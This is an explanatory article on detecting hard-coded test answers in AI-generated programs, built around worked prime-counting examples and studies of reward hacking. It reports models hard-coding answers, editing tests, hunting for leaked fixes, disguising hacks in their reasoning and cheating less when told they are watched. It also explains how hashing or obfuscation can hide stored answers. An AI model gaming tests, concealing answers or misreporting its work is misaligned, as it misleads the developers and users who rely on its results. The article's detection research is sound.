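# Detecting hard-coded test answers in generated programs

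## What counts as a hard-coded test answer?

A hard-coded test answer is an output that a person or language model has written into a program for one particular tested input, in place of the computation that should produce it. A program made only of such answers passes its tests but is useless for any other input. The problem has become more pressing now that language models write a great deal of software and their developers and users judge the code mostly by running tests. Possible checks include running extra tests that the model never saw, analysing the source code, and having a second language model judge it.

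Any programming task starts from a specification, a statement of what the program must do for every valid input. Nobody can test all of those inputs, so a tester picks a few, works out the right answer for each, and accepts the program if its outputs match. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. The simplest oracle is a list of stored answers, often from a reference solution, a program the tester already trusts.

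A program that passes its tests gives correct answers on the few inputs tested. To conclude that it is correct on all inputs, the tester has to assume that its author was trying to meet the specification and not just pass the tests. That assumption is fairly safe if the author has never seen the tests, but much less safe with visible tests, the input and answer pairs that a model can read or run while it writes the program. Coding agents (language models that can open files, run commands and revise their own work) usually have visible tests because programmers find mistakes by running tests.

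Training weakens the assumption further. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt automatically, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual set-up for coding models, in which the tasks come from real software repositories and the model is rewarded for passing the test suite. A program that solves the task and a program that returns stored answers earn the same score, so training makes both more frequent. Even without training, a developer who generates a hundred candidate programs and keeps the ones that pass will keep those that return stored answers along with the real solutions.

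Reward hacking is when a model scores well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. Some researchers use "specification gaming" for much the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models in its evaluation did this across varied tasks, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the reasoning an OpenAI model wrote while reward hacking in training. The model's program kept running out of time, and the model wrote that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned. Its reasoning ended with "Let's hack," after a plan to exploit this by having the program report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

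### Four programs that pass the same tests

A small task makes the differences easier to see. The specification is "count the primes up to n", where n is any non-negative integer. Three visible tests check that the program returns 4 for n = 10, 25 for n = 100, and 168 for n = 1000. Each of the four Python programs below passes all three.

Program A is a correct sieve. It first marks every number from 2 to n as prime, then strikes out the multiples of each prime it reaches and counts what remains.

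```python
# Program A
def count_primes(n):
    if n < 2:
        return 0
    is_prime = [False, False] + [True] * (n - 1)
    for p in range(2, n + 1):
        if is_prime[p]:
            for m in range(p * p, n + 1, p):
                is_prime[m] = False
    return sum(is_prime)
```

Program B is a chain of if-statements.

```python
# Program B
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 10:
        return 4
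    if n == 100:
        return 25
    if n == 1000:
        return 168
    return 0
```

Program C replaces the computation with a lookup table that matches inputs to the same three answers. The table's keys are hashes, numbers that a fixed scrambling rule produces from the inputs, rather than the inputs themselves.

```python
# Program C
TABLE = {774553834: 4, 3450571044: 25, 145972072: 168}

def count_primes(n):
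    key = n * 2654435761 % 2**32
    return TABLE.get(key, 0)
```

A reader who searches Program C for the tested input 1000 will not find it. The scrambling does not reduce the program's accuracy on the tests. Because the multiplier is odd, no two inputs below 2³² (about 4.3 billion) share a key, so in that range the table contains entries only for 10, 100 and 1000.

Program D is a hybrid solution, a general but faulty algorithm with a stored answer for the visible test it would fail.

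```python
# Program D
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 1000:
        return 168
    count = 1 if n >= 2 else 0
    for k in range(3, n + 1, 2):
        if pow(2, k - 1, k) == 1:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The general part of Program D counts the number 2 and every odd number k that passes the base-2 Fermat test, which checks that 2 to the power k − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by k. By Fermat's little theorem, every odd prime passes. Nearly all odd composite numbers fail, but a few pass, the smallest being 341 (11 × 31). Since 2¹⁰ is 1024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves remainder 1, and so does 2³⁴⁰, which is 2¹⁰ raised to the 34th power. Only two other odd composites below 1000 pass, 561 (3 × 11 × 17) and 645 (3 × 5 × 43). The loop therefore returns 171 for n = 1000, which is three too many, but the first two lines of the function prevent any test from reaching this error.

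The outputs on a few other inputs look like this:

| n | A (sieve) | B (if-statements) | C (hashed table) | D (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (visible test) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 100 (visible test) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 340 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| 341 | 68 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| 999 | 168 | 0 | 0 | 171 |
| 1000 (visible test) | 168 | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 1229 | 0 | 0 | 1251 |

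Programs B and C fail on almost any new input. Program D is right for every n up to 340 and wrong for every larger n except 1000, though its errors are small (under 2% at 10,000). Someone who tried it on a few small numbers would have good reason to trust it.

For Program D, the input 341 with the answer 68 is a witness test because the specification requires that answer, the reference solution gives it, and the suspect program does not. A single witness test proves that a program is faulty, but not that it contains hard-coded answers, since ordinary bugs have witness tests too.

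### Constants, base cases, caches and heuristics

Plenty of legitimate code contains stored values and treats some inputs differently from others. In its first two lines, Program A returns 0 for any n below 2. This base case is legitimate because the specification sets those inputs apart. There are no primes below 2, so 0 is the right answer for every input the condition covers. But nothing in the specification sets 1000 apart from 999 or 1001, and 1000 is special only because it appears in the tests. Special-casing here means writing code that picks out particular tested inputs and treats them differently from all others.

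Precomputed constants are harder to classify. A program that counts the primes up to n might store the exact counts at every multiple of a million, so that it only needs to sieve from the last such multiple up to n. These constants are stored answers, but they are legitimate because the program uses them to get the right result for every n, including values that nobody tested.

Or suppose we delete the line about 1000 from Program D and add a rule that the loop must skip 341, 561 and 645. Naming three particular numbers in the source looks suspicious, but the new program is right for every n up to 1104, since the next composite to pass the Fermat test is 1105. It is therefore correct if the specification says that n never exceeds 1000, and faulty if the specification sets no limit. By the same logic, a list of all the answers from 0 to 1000 would be a correct, if clumsy, program for the limited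 task. So one often needs the specification as well as the code to tell whether a constant is legitimate.

A cache stores results that a program computes while it runs, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Emptying the cache slows the program but doesn't change its answers. This suggests a rough test for any stored value, which is to remove it and check whether the answers change. Without its stored value, Program D gives 171 for n = 1000 and fails. The test is only rough because removing a base case can also break a legitimate program.

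Program A is harder to classify if it starts with a cache that already contains the answers for 10, 100 and 1000. Every output is right, and no witness test exists. But these are the inputs in the visible tests, and the sieve never runs on them, so those tests would not reveal a bug in the sieve.

Whether this program counts as hard-coded depends on whether the definition concerns how the program behaves or what the agent did when writing it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, counts a program as hard-coded if it handles tests "in a way that does not provide a general solution". The program with the prefilled cache does provide one, so it probably would not count. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) fixed a definition based on the agent's acts before analysing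 any data. Under it, an agent hard-codes when it takes an answer from the problem statement or a visible example, or uses any lookup that returns a canned value instead of computing one. A strict reading would include the prefilled cache. The choice of definition affects detection because a check that runs the program can find only wrong outputs, while a check that reads the source can find stored answers even when they do no harm.

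The remaining category is best-effort heuristics, which are shortcuts that fit the kind of inputs in the tests but do not solve the problem in general. Program D without its first two lines would be one, and it would openly fail the visible test at 1000. Gabor and colleagues separate heuristics from reward hacking because a partial method can be an honest best effort by an agent that could not find a full solution. They still count heuristics as undesirable, and some are, such as a program that works out small cases by brute force and returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right.

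The code rarely reveals which kind of heuristic it is. An author could write the Fermat loop believing it is correct, but is much less likely to write the line about 1000 by accident. Most likely, the author ran the tests, saw 171 where 168 should be, and corrected that one output instead of the method. A stored answer exactly where the general part fails is therefore stronger evidence of special-casing than either the stored answer or the failure alone. If a comment such as "approximate above 340" were added, the program would be just as faulty, but it wouldn't mislead anyone.

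### Tasks whose tests reject correct programs

All of this assumes that the visible tests are right, which is sometimes false. Suppose the specification is "return any prime between n and 2n", but the test for n = 10 accepts only 13, although 11, 17 and 19 are also valid. A correct program that returns 11 fails, and its author can pass the test only by guessing which rule the tester followed or by storing 13.

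Gabor and colleagues found defects of this kind in nine of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming tasks. They call these nine problems ambiguous. In some, the checker accepts only one output although the problem statement allows several; in others, a test breaks the problem's own rules. If the expected output follows an unstated rule, such as always being first in alphabetical order, an agent can work out the rule from the examples and compute the answer. In one problem, however, the expected outputs were completely arbitrary, so hard-coding them or changing the tests were practically the only ways to pass.

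This blurs the boundary because the stored answer can be correct. For example, a program might use a general method that finds a valid prime for every n, with an added line that returns 13 for n = 10. All its outputs meet the specification and it passes the defective test, but adding that line is still plain hard-coding. It seems fair to put a good part of the blame on the tester. Ideally, the agent would report that the test is broken.

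In Gomez's experiment, eight models attempted nine ambiguous problems five times each, for 360 runs per condition. With no special instructions, agents hard-coded an answer or changed the test files in 23.6% of runs. The rate was close to zero on nine control problems with correct checkers. A written policy against hard-coding and test editing reduced the rate to 9.7%, a tool for reporting suspected defects to an independent authority reduced it to 15.0%, and the two together reduced it to 5.3%. The share of problems the agents really solved hardly changed, at 50.6% before and 52.5% after.

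In this setting, much of the hard-coding came from agents that faced a blocked task and had no approved way to report it. But 19 cases remained under the combined measures, all from two Gemini models. The estimate comes from only nine problems, with individual rates from 2.5% to 77.5%, so another nine might give quite a different average.

### Editing the tests and copying a published fix

An agent can also pass by changing the tests, such as by rewriting an expected answer, deleting a test it cannot pass, or altering the checking script. The program it submits could be anything, including an honest failed attempt or even a correct solution, so the evidence is in the test files. Comparing them with an untouched copy will generally show whether they were changed. Hard-coding leaves the test files intact, so its evidence is in the program.

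The two behaviours also respond differently to instructions. Of the 85 cheating runs Gomez found at the start, 50 involved hard-coding and 35 involved changed test files. After the agents received the written policy, hard-coding fell to 12 runs and test editing only to 23. An overall figure for "reward hacking" can therefore hide a large change in their relative shares.

A borderline case is a program that opens the test file while it runs, finds the current input there, and returns the answer listed beside it. The source contains no answers and the file is unchanged. Gabor and colleagues class this as hard-coding, which seems right because the program still replaces the computation with a lookup. It fails on any input that is missing from the file.

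Copying a published fix is further from the central case of hard-coding. Many coding tasks for training and evaluation come from the history of real projects, where a human programmer has already fixed the fault, and that fix may still be on the machine. Gui set up an environment in which no such answer could leak, and nearly every model still looked for one. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the internal storage of Git (the tool that records a project's past versions), and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. They did this most often on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence.

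An agent that copies a fix has avoided the work, so any measure of its ability will be wrong. But the copied program is usually a real solution. In the prime-counting task, copying would amount to finding Program A in someone else's library. Program A gives the right answer for every n, so no witness test exists, and checking the program's behaviour can't reveal that it was copied. The evidence of copying is in the record of commands the agent ran.

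Searching for hidden tests, by contrast, can lead to hard-coding. Evaluators often keep held-out tests of the same task, which they don't show the model and run afterwards. If an agent finds them, they become visible tests, and it can add their answers to a chain of if-statements like the one in Program B.

### How often current models do it

The most recent broad measurement is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated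 in 4.1% of runs, the four open-weight models in between 16.6% and 44.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty is considerable, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

These are rates of cheating in general. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Behaviour like this has little to do with stored test answers, so a model's score on the tracker is weak evidence about how often it would write something like Program B.

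Other benchmarks also give quite different numbers for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs that tempts agents with easy shortcuts. The two models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. In one HoneyBench environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

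The post reports a couple of days' work, and its author calls it very tentative. Still, if a model cheats less when told that someone is measuring its behaviour, a low cheating score on a recognisable benchmark may understate how much it cheats in ordinary work. Two of peralice's other observations come closer to hard-coding. On a public task about speeding up software, Fable 5.2 tailored some of its optimisations to the evaluation's inputs. In some runs, its description of a solution also gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, enough to misstate what the program did.

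Laboratories publish their own figures in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how they were tested. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic has since replaced both models. Impossible problems are useful for measurement because no honest program can pass, so every pass is a hack (the benchmark ImpossibleBench uses the same idea). But they also put models under the same kind of pressure as ambiguous tests, and models cheat on them far more often than on sound tasks.

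Figures for hard-coding alone are scarce. In Gomez's baseline, a GPT-4o judge found hard-coded answers in 50 of 360 runs, or about 14%. But the problems were defective, and Gomez had screened fourteen models and kept only the eight that cheated at least 8% of the time. Rates are much lower on sound problems. In EvilGenie, three commercial coding agents running 2025 models hard-coded answers on between 0% and 2.1% of such problems. For the better current models, a rate of a few per cent or less seems a reasonable guess on a well-specified task with correct tests, and a much higher rate if the task is very hard or its tests are broken.

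Asking a model whether it hard-coded an answer is not a dependable way to find out. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit the cheating when AISI asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. These tests used cybersecurity tasks, not programs with stored answers.

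## What can a program hide about its memorised answers?

A model's account of its own work is unreliable, so a tester has to look for hard-coded answers in the program itself. How much the tester can find depends on where the author put the answers and how the program recognises the matching inputs. The table sorts these possibilities into five degrees of concealment, with examples from the prime-counting task.

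| Degree of concealment | Example | What a reader can find in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open special cases | Program B | The tested inputs and their answers |
| 2. Answers moved to a data file or produced by arithmetic | The formula below | A file name or an unexplained formula |
| 3. Inputs recognised only through a hash | Program C | The answers, but not the inputs |
| 4. Hybrid solution | Program D | A general algorithm and a few stored answers |
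| 5. Heuristic fitted to the tests | Program D without its first two lines | An algorithm and no stored answers |

### From open special cases to heuristics

Anyone who can compare the code with the tests can easily spot an undisguised special case. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reproduces one that GPT-4.1 wrote. The program checks whether the caller has asked for `other_method`, the exact name in the test, and, if so, supplies a method that returns the string the test expects.

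The number in the code doesn't have to match a test, though. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists thresholds as a cheating pattern. The program handles the reported failure separately whenever some value passes a limit, and the defect remains. In Program B, for example, the condition for 1000 could become "if n is above 900, return 168". The number 900 appears in no test. The new line is also correct for every n from 997 to 1008, because 997 and 1009 are consecutive primes.

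A more careful author takes the answers out of the code. The program can read them from a data file, which a reviewer of a large project may well pass over among hundreds of others. Arithmetic can remove them altogether. Some curve of the form a + bn + cn² passes through any three points with different values of n, so one formula can reproduce all three visible tests:

(1,418,000 + 215,270n − 67n²) / 891,000

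A program that is supposed to count the primes up to n can hide memorised answers in the coefficients of a quadratic. One such quadratic gives the correct counts of 4, 25 and 168 at n = 10, 100 and 1000, yet when expanded it contains none of those six numbers, and it needs no condition that tests for an input. Rounded down, the same formula gives 13 primes up to 50, where the correct count is 15, and −5102 primes up to 10,000.

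Program C hides the inputs but leaves the three answers visible. Its scrambling is also easy to reverse. Multiplying the first key by 244,002,641 and taking the remainder after division by 2³² gives back the input, 10. Cryptographic hash functions have no known shortcut of this kind. Coding agents sometimes store answers under hashes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a supposed C compiler that looked up its test programs this way.

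None of this makes the program better at counting primes. Of the 1,001 inputs from 0 to 1000, Programs B and C get only five right and Program D gets 342. A hybrid solution is harder to detect mainly because it makes fewer mistakes.

Hybrids occur in practice, but not often. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran five models on 100 contest problems in four programming languages. The agents could read every test and were told in the prompt that no other tests mattered. In the 2,000 runs, the researchers found two cases of cheating, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, found one test that contradicted it, and added an exception for that exact input. There may have been more cases, because the researchers inspected only the programs that a language model had flagged as suspicious.

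A faulty heuristic can pass every visible test without a hard-coded exception. If the largest visible test had been n = 300, the Fermat loop in Program D would have passed them all without the stored answer 168, and the source would contain no memorised answer. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to know the relevant number theory or try an input above 340.

A program can also combine these techniques. A hash like the one in Program C could hide the exception for 1000 in Program D, leaving a mostly correct program with one unreadable special case.

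### Hidden inputs and visible errors

An author can hide which inputs a program recognises, but anyone who runs it on an input and knows the right answer can tell if the output is wrong. Programs B and C look different, yet they return the same output for every n below 2³². Rewriting either one won't make it return 15, the correct answer for n = 50, unless the author adds that answer or a way of counting primes.

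A program can also check whether it is running inside a test and behave differently if so. Detecting the test doesn't give the program an answer it lacks. The main exception is a program that can access a correct solution while it runs, for instance by calling one already installed on the tester's machine.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the asymmetry from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to move readers' notes from one record to another and report how many moves had failed because of a conflict. The only relevant test contained one conflict, and a program by GPT-5.6 Sol reported 1 whenever any conflict occurred. Yao and colleagues wrote a new test that varied the number of conflicts. The reference solution passed, but the model's program failed when there were two or more, so they could show it was wrong without working out why the 1 was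 there.

The tester still has to try a revealing input and recognise that the output is wrong. Finding such an input takes more luck with Program D than with Program B.

### How well can code hide an input?

Cryptographers have studied how to hide inputs in a very simple kind of program called a point function, which returns 1 if its input x equals a secret value α and 0 otherwise. Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Cryptographers hold it to a strict standard called the virtual black box, under which someone with the rewritten code can efficiently work out only what they could also have worked out by running it.

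No obfuscator meets this standard for all programs. Boaz Barak and others showed this by constructing functions with a secret that nobody can efficiently learn by running them, but that anyone can extract from any code that computes them. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) later proved that point functions can be obfuscated to this standard in an idealised setting.

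Their construction is the common way of storing passwords. The program contains the value ρ = R(α), where R is a hash function. Given an input x, it returns 1 if R(x) equals ρ. In the proof, R is a random oracle, an imaginary hash function whose output for each input is random and independent of all its other outputs. Under this assumption, a reader can learn nothing useful about α from ρ without trying α itself.

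No real hash function is a random oracle. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) avoids using one by assuming that an extremely good one-way permutation exists. This is a reversible scrambling of n-bit strings that is easy to compute and hard to undo. Wee assumed that an algorithm of size s can recover the original string with probability at most sᶜ/2ⁿ for some constant c, which is not much better than the 1/2ⁿ chance of a blind guess. The secrecy standard is also slightly weaker than the one above. Wee did not argue that the assumption is reasonable, but showed that something similar is necessary. Obfuscating point functions would be impossible if circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given logic circuit output 1, could be solved noticeably faster than by trying every input.

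A test answer is usually more than a yes or no. Wee's method also covers functions that release a longer output for the secret input, which *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* studies. Such a function acts like one row of a lookup table, with both the input and the answer unreadable until someone supplies the input. So an author could, in principle, hide both the inputs and the answers in Program C. Combining several rows takes some care because, as Lynn and colleagues point out, the simplest construction lets a reader see whether two programs hide the same input, though this is easy to fix.

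These proofs protect the secret input, but they don't hide the fact that the program checks for one. If a prime counter hashes n and compares the result with stored values, a reviewer can notice that this is strange without learning what the values stand for.

The protection also depends on how hard the input is to guess. Wee observes that someone who sees an obfuscated password can do little better than a dictionary attack, trying likely candidates one at a time. Dictionary attacks often work on passwords, and test inputs tend to be much easier to guess. A tester who has the visible tests can use them as the dictionary and identify every entry in Program C in three tries. A reviewer who has only the code could count up from 0 and reach 1000 in 1,001 tries, even if the program used a perfect hash.

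Making a hidden lookup table longer doesn't protect its answers much either, because an attacker can check each row separately. Lynn and colleagues describe the same weakness in a document protected by five passwords, each of which an attacker has narrowed down to 10,000 candidates. There are 10²⁰ combinations, but an attacker who can check the passwords separately needs at most 50,000 tries.

Hashing hides a test input best when the input is long and unpredictable, such as a list of a thousand random numbers, and the reviewer does not have it. The reviewer might not have it if an agent found hidden tests that the reviewer could not access.

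### Why no detector can settle every case

Running a program on new inputs can expose errors, but no tool can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has any. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a tool for any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks. Counting primes correctly is one such property.

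No detector can always determine whether a program that passes its tests will fail on other inputs. For example, a prime counter could return stored answers for the tested inputs, 10, 100 and 1000. For any other n, it could run an unrelated program Q to the end, and then run the sieve from Program A. This counter passes the visible tests whatever Q is. On every other input, it answers correctly if Q eventually stops and never answers if Q runs for ever. A perfect detector could therefore be used to determine whether Q stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every Q.

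In *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, Al-Bataineh (2026) applies Rice's theorem to tools that generate patches for faulty software. A patch overfits if it passes the tests but fails on some other input. Since correctness on all inputs is undecidable, no finite set of tests can establish it in general, and some risk of overfitting always remains. Al-Bataineh adds that developers often have no full specification. The tests then record only part of what they want, and no detector can reliably infer the rest.

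These are two separate obstacles. The argument about Q applies even to the prime-counting task, which has a complete specification. When the specification is incomplete, a tester may see an output and still be unable to tell whether it is wrong.

The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors. It concerns all possible programs, and coding agents rarely write anything like the prime counter with Q inside. A detector could be right about nearly every program it is given in practice, or answer "unknown" when it can't decide. Al-Bataineh gives an example of an "unknown" answer from an automatic tool for proving that programs stop, and says that overfitting can be reduced.

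Some restricted cases are fully decidable. If the specification limits n to 1000 and sets a time limit, 1,001 runs can test every allowed input. Al-Bataineh also lists code without loops and checks that cover only a bounded number of steps. People can also prove particular programs correct, including Program A. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the text of a program. A search can check whether the source compares its input with 1000, although an author who expects the search can write the comparison another way.

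Al-Bataineh suggests that developers report the share of possible inputs on which nobody has verified a patch. This would be more honest than reporting only a pass rate. But when the range of inputs is unlimited, the share is the same for Program A and Program B after three tests, so it gives no reason to suspect one more than the other.

### Deliberate hiding and code that is hard to read

Code can be obscure without anyone meaning to hide anything. In another example from *ImpossibleBench*, OpenAI's o3 faced a test with two contradictory requirements and wrote comparison operators that change their behaviour after an earlier comparison. This is certainly cheating, but the code is probably convoluted because only code with some kind of memory can satisfy a test that contradicts itself.

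The same goes for hashes. When the inputs are whole files, programmers often use a hash as a short label for each one. That reason doesn't apply to Program C, because 1000 is already a short label.

Other code appears to contain memorised answers but actually calculates them. Gabor and colleagues describe one such program, which they did not count as reward hacking. It calculates its result, then compares it with eight specific numbers and prints each one in a particular format. The list is there only because the tests require a different, arbitrary number of decimal places for each answer.

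Even when a reviewer is right about why a program fails, the program may not show what its author intended. In the Open Library case, the task description's example mentioned recording "one failure", which a reader could have taken to mean that the whole operation fails once. Yao and colleagues concluded that the constant was "not proof of deliberate gaming" and made no claim about intent. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. More often, an agent had built database features that each passed their own tests but didn't work together. The researchers attribute this to working on one test at a time.

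The record of how the agent worked may be better evidence of intent. The judge in Gomez's experiment was given only the problem and the final code, so it could not see that most of the hard-coding began with the agent opening the test file. A full record might show an agent reading the expected answers and then writing matching constants, or failing several runs and then adding a special case for one input. Yao and colleagues tell their auditing agent to look for these signs but to treat them as "supporting only, never primary". That seems right, because honest programmers also read tests. The record can show that an agent knew it was storing an answer, but to show that it was also hiding the answer, an auditor would want something with no other plausible purpose, like the hash in Program C or a comment that calls the stored answers a calibration table.

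A model's written reasoning can help reveal hard-coded answers when it is candid. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sorts a model's reasoning about a known hack into three categories. The reasoning may acknowledge the hack by describing how it works. It may disguise the hack by giving it a false purpose, for example by claiming that a change is a security measure when it actually forces the tests to pass. Or it may hide the hack completely and read like an ordinary attempt at the problem. Disguise is fairly strong evidence of deception, but reasoning that never mentions a hack is not evidence that the program lacks one.

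Developers can also look inside the model. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that analyses of its internal activity indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that internal patterns related to concealment had already appeared in earlier Mythos versions. The newsletter kenhuangus recounts that an early version got an exact answer by a prohibited method and then tried to disguise how accurate the answer was. This resembles disguising a stored test answer, but none of these reports is about hard-coding, and outsiders generally can't examine a commercial model's internals.

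A model might hide memorised answers without intending to. If a developer trains it against a detector, programs the detector misses can still earn rewards, so hidden answers could become more common even if the model never reasons about hiding them. One way to look for intent would be to give a model the same tasks twice and warn it in only one of the two runs that someone will read the code. If hashed inputs appeared mostly in the run with the warning, it would be hard to explain them as a convenience.

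## How much do held-out tests catch?

A tester can catch a hard-coded program without reading it by running it on inputs that the model never saw. If the program gives a wrong answer on a fraction e of all inputs, it passes a test on one randomly chosen input with probability 1 − e, and m independent tests with probability (1 − e)ᵐ.

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, so its chance of passing all m tests is (1 − e)^m. To catch it 95% of the time, the tester needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 0.05. Solving for m gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e), where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, m is about 3/e. For a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, the exact figure is 299 tests.

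The chance that a held-out test catches a program depends only on which inputs the program gets wrong, so disguising the source code makes no difference. Programs B and C are each right on only four of the inputs from 1 to 1,000, so one random test from that range catches either of them 99.6% of the time. Program D is wrong on 659 of those inputs, so one random test catches it 65.9% of the time and three catch it 96% of the time.

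| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Chance that it passes 10 random tests | Tests needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 65.9% (Program D) | 0.002% | 3 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

A program that fails on one input in ten will pass a set of ten held-out tests about a third of the time.

The 95% is the chance of catching a program that is wrong on a given share of inputs, not the chance that a program that passes is correct. The latter also depends on how many bad programs the tester started with. If a developer generates a hundred programs that are each wrong on 1% of inputs and runs 299 tests on each, about five will pass. Keeping the chance that any of them passes below 5% takes 757 tests per program, which is only about two and a half times as many.

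### Conditions for the bound

The bound holds only if the tests are fresh, come from the inputs that matter, and have correct answers. A test is fresh if nothing about it could have influenced the program. The tester would learn nothing new about Program D by rerunning the three visible tests a thousand times.

The choice of inputs matters because e depends on the range the tester draws from. Program D is never wrong for n up to 300, so no number of tests in that range will catch it. Even in the right range, random tests can miss rare errors. Suppose a program uses the same base-2 Fermat test as Program D to decide whether a single number up to one million is prime. Each composite number that passes the Fermat test makes only one answer wrong, whereas in the counting task it makes every later count wrong as well. There are 245 such numbers below a million, so the program would pass 299 random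 tests 93% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time would take more than 12,000 tests. A tester who knew some number theory would catch it with a single test by trying 341.

Wrong expected answers cause the opposite problem. If one stored answer in a thousand is wrong, a correct program will fail at least one of 299 tests about 26% of the time. Adding tests raises that rate, so a larger suite needs a more reliable test oracle.

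### Test overfitting in program repair

Researchers ran into this problem well before language models wrote much code. Automated program repair tools take a faulty program and a set of tests, then search for an edit that makes every test pass. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that most earlier evaluations had judged these edits with the same tests that guided the search. They ran two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, and judged the resulting edits with a separate set of tests.

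Both tools work by trial and error. GenProg deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, then keeps and recombines the versions that pass more tests. TrpAutoRepair tries single random edits. Any overfitting must come from the search itself, because neither tool can intend to cheat.

The faulty programs were 998 versions of six short C assignments from a beginners' course. Each assignment had one set of tests that the instructor wrote from the specification and a second set that the researchers generated to exercise every branch of a reference solution. In the main experiment, the tools used the instructor's tests to try to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of those tests. GenProg found a patch for 466 of these versions and TrpAutoRepair for 444. Every patch passed all the instructor's tests, but for both tools the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out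 tests.

Programs that had passed most of their tests before repair were at least as likely to lose working behaviour as to gain it. Patches were worse when the tools received only some of the instructor's tests. Each assignment had only six to ten held-out tests, so the score for any single patch is rough, but the pattern across thousands of patches is clear enough.

*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) comes closer to measuring how much held-out tests catch. The study collected 638 patches that 14 repair tools had produced for real Java bugs. Human analysts had already judged each patch correct or overfitting. Two test generators ran the human-written fix on random inputs and recorded its behaviour as the expected answer. A patch counted as overfitting if it behaved differently from the fix on any of these tests.

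The researchers generated almost 4.5 million tests, which caught 274 of the 381 patches (72%) that the analysts had labelled overfitting. The other 107 presumably fail only on inputs that a random generator seldom produces. The tests also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. The analysts had mislabelled ten of those, and the other six were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from inputs that the program was never meant to accept, and three came from optimisations or flaws in the human fix.

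Repair tools based on language models also overfit. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, Ahmed, Shinnar and colleagues (2025) used 449 bug reports from real Python projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For each report, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated test, and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the hidden ones.

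The researchers then showed the model the failing test and its error logs and let it revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Claude produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised its overall rate of such failures to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rose to 35.9%. In one case, Claude chained three text replacements to satisfy a test about quotation marks. Hiding the generated test from the model during revision didn't help much. Well over half of the revised patches that passed it still failed the hidden tests, probably because the model kept revising until a particular test passed.

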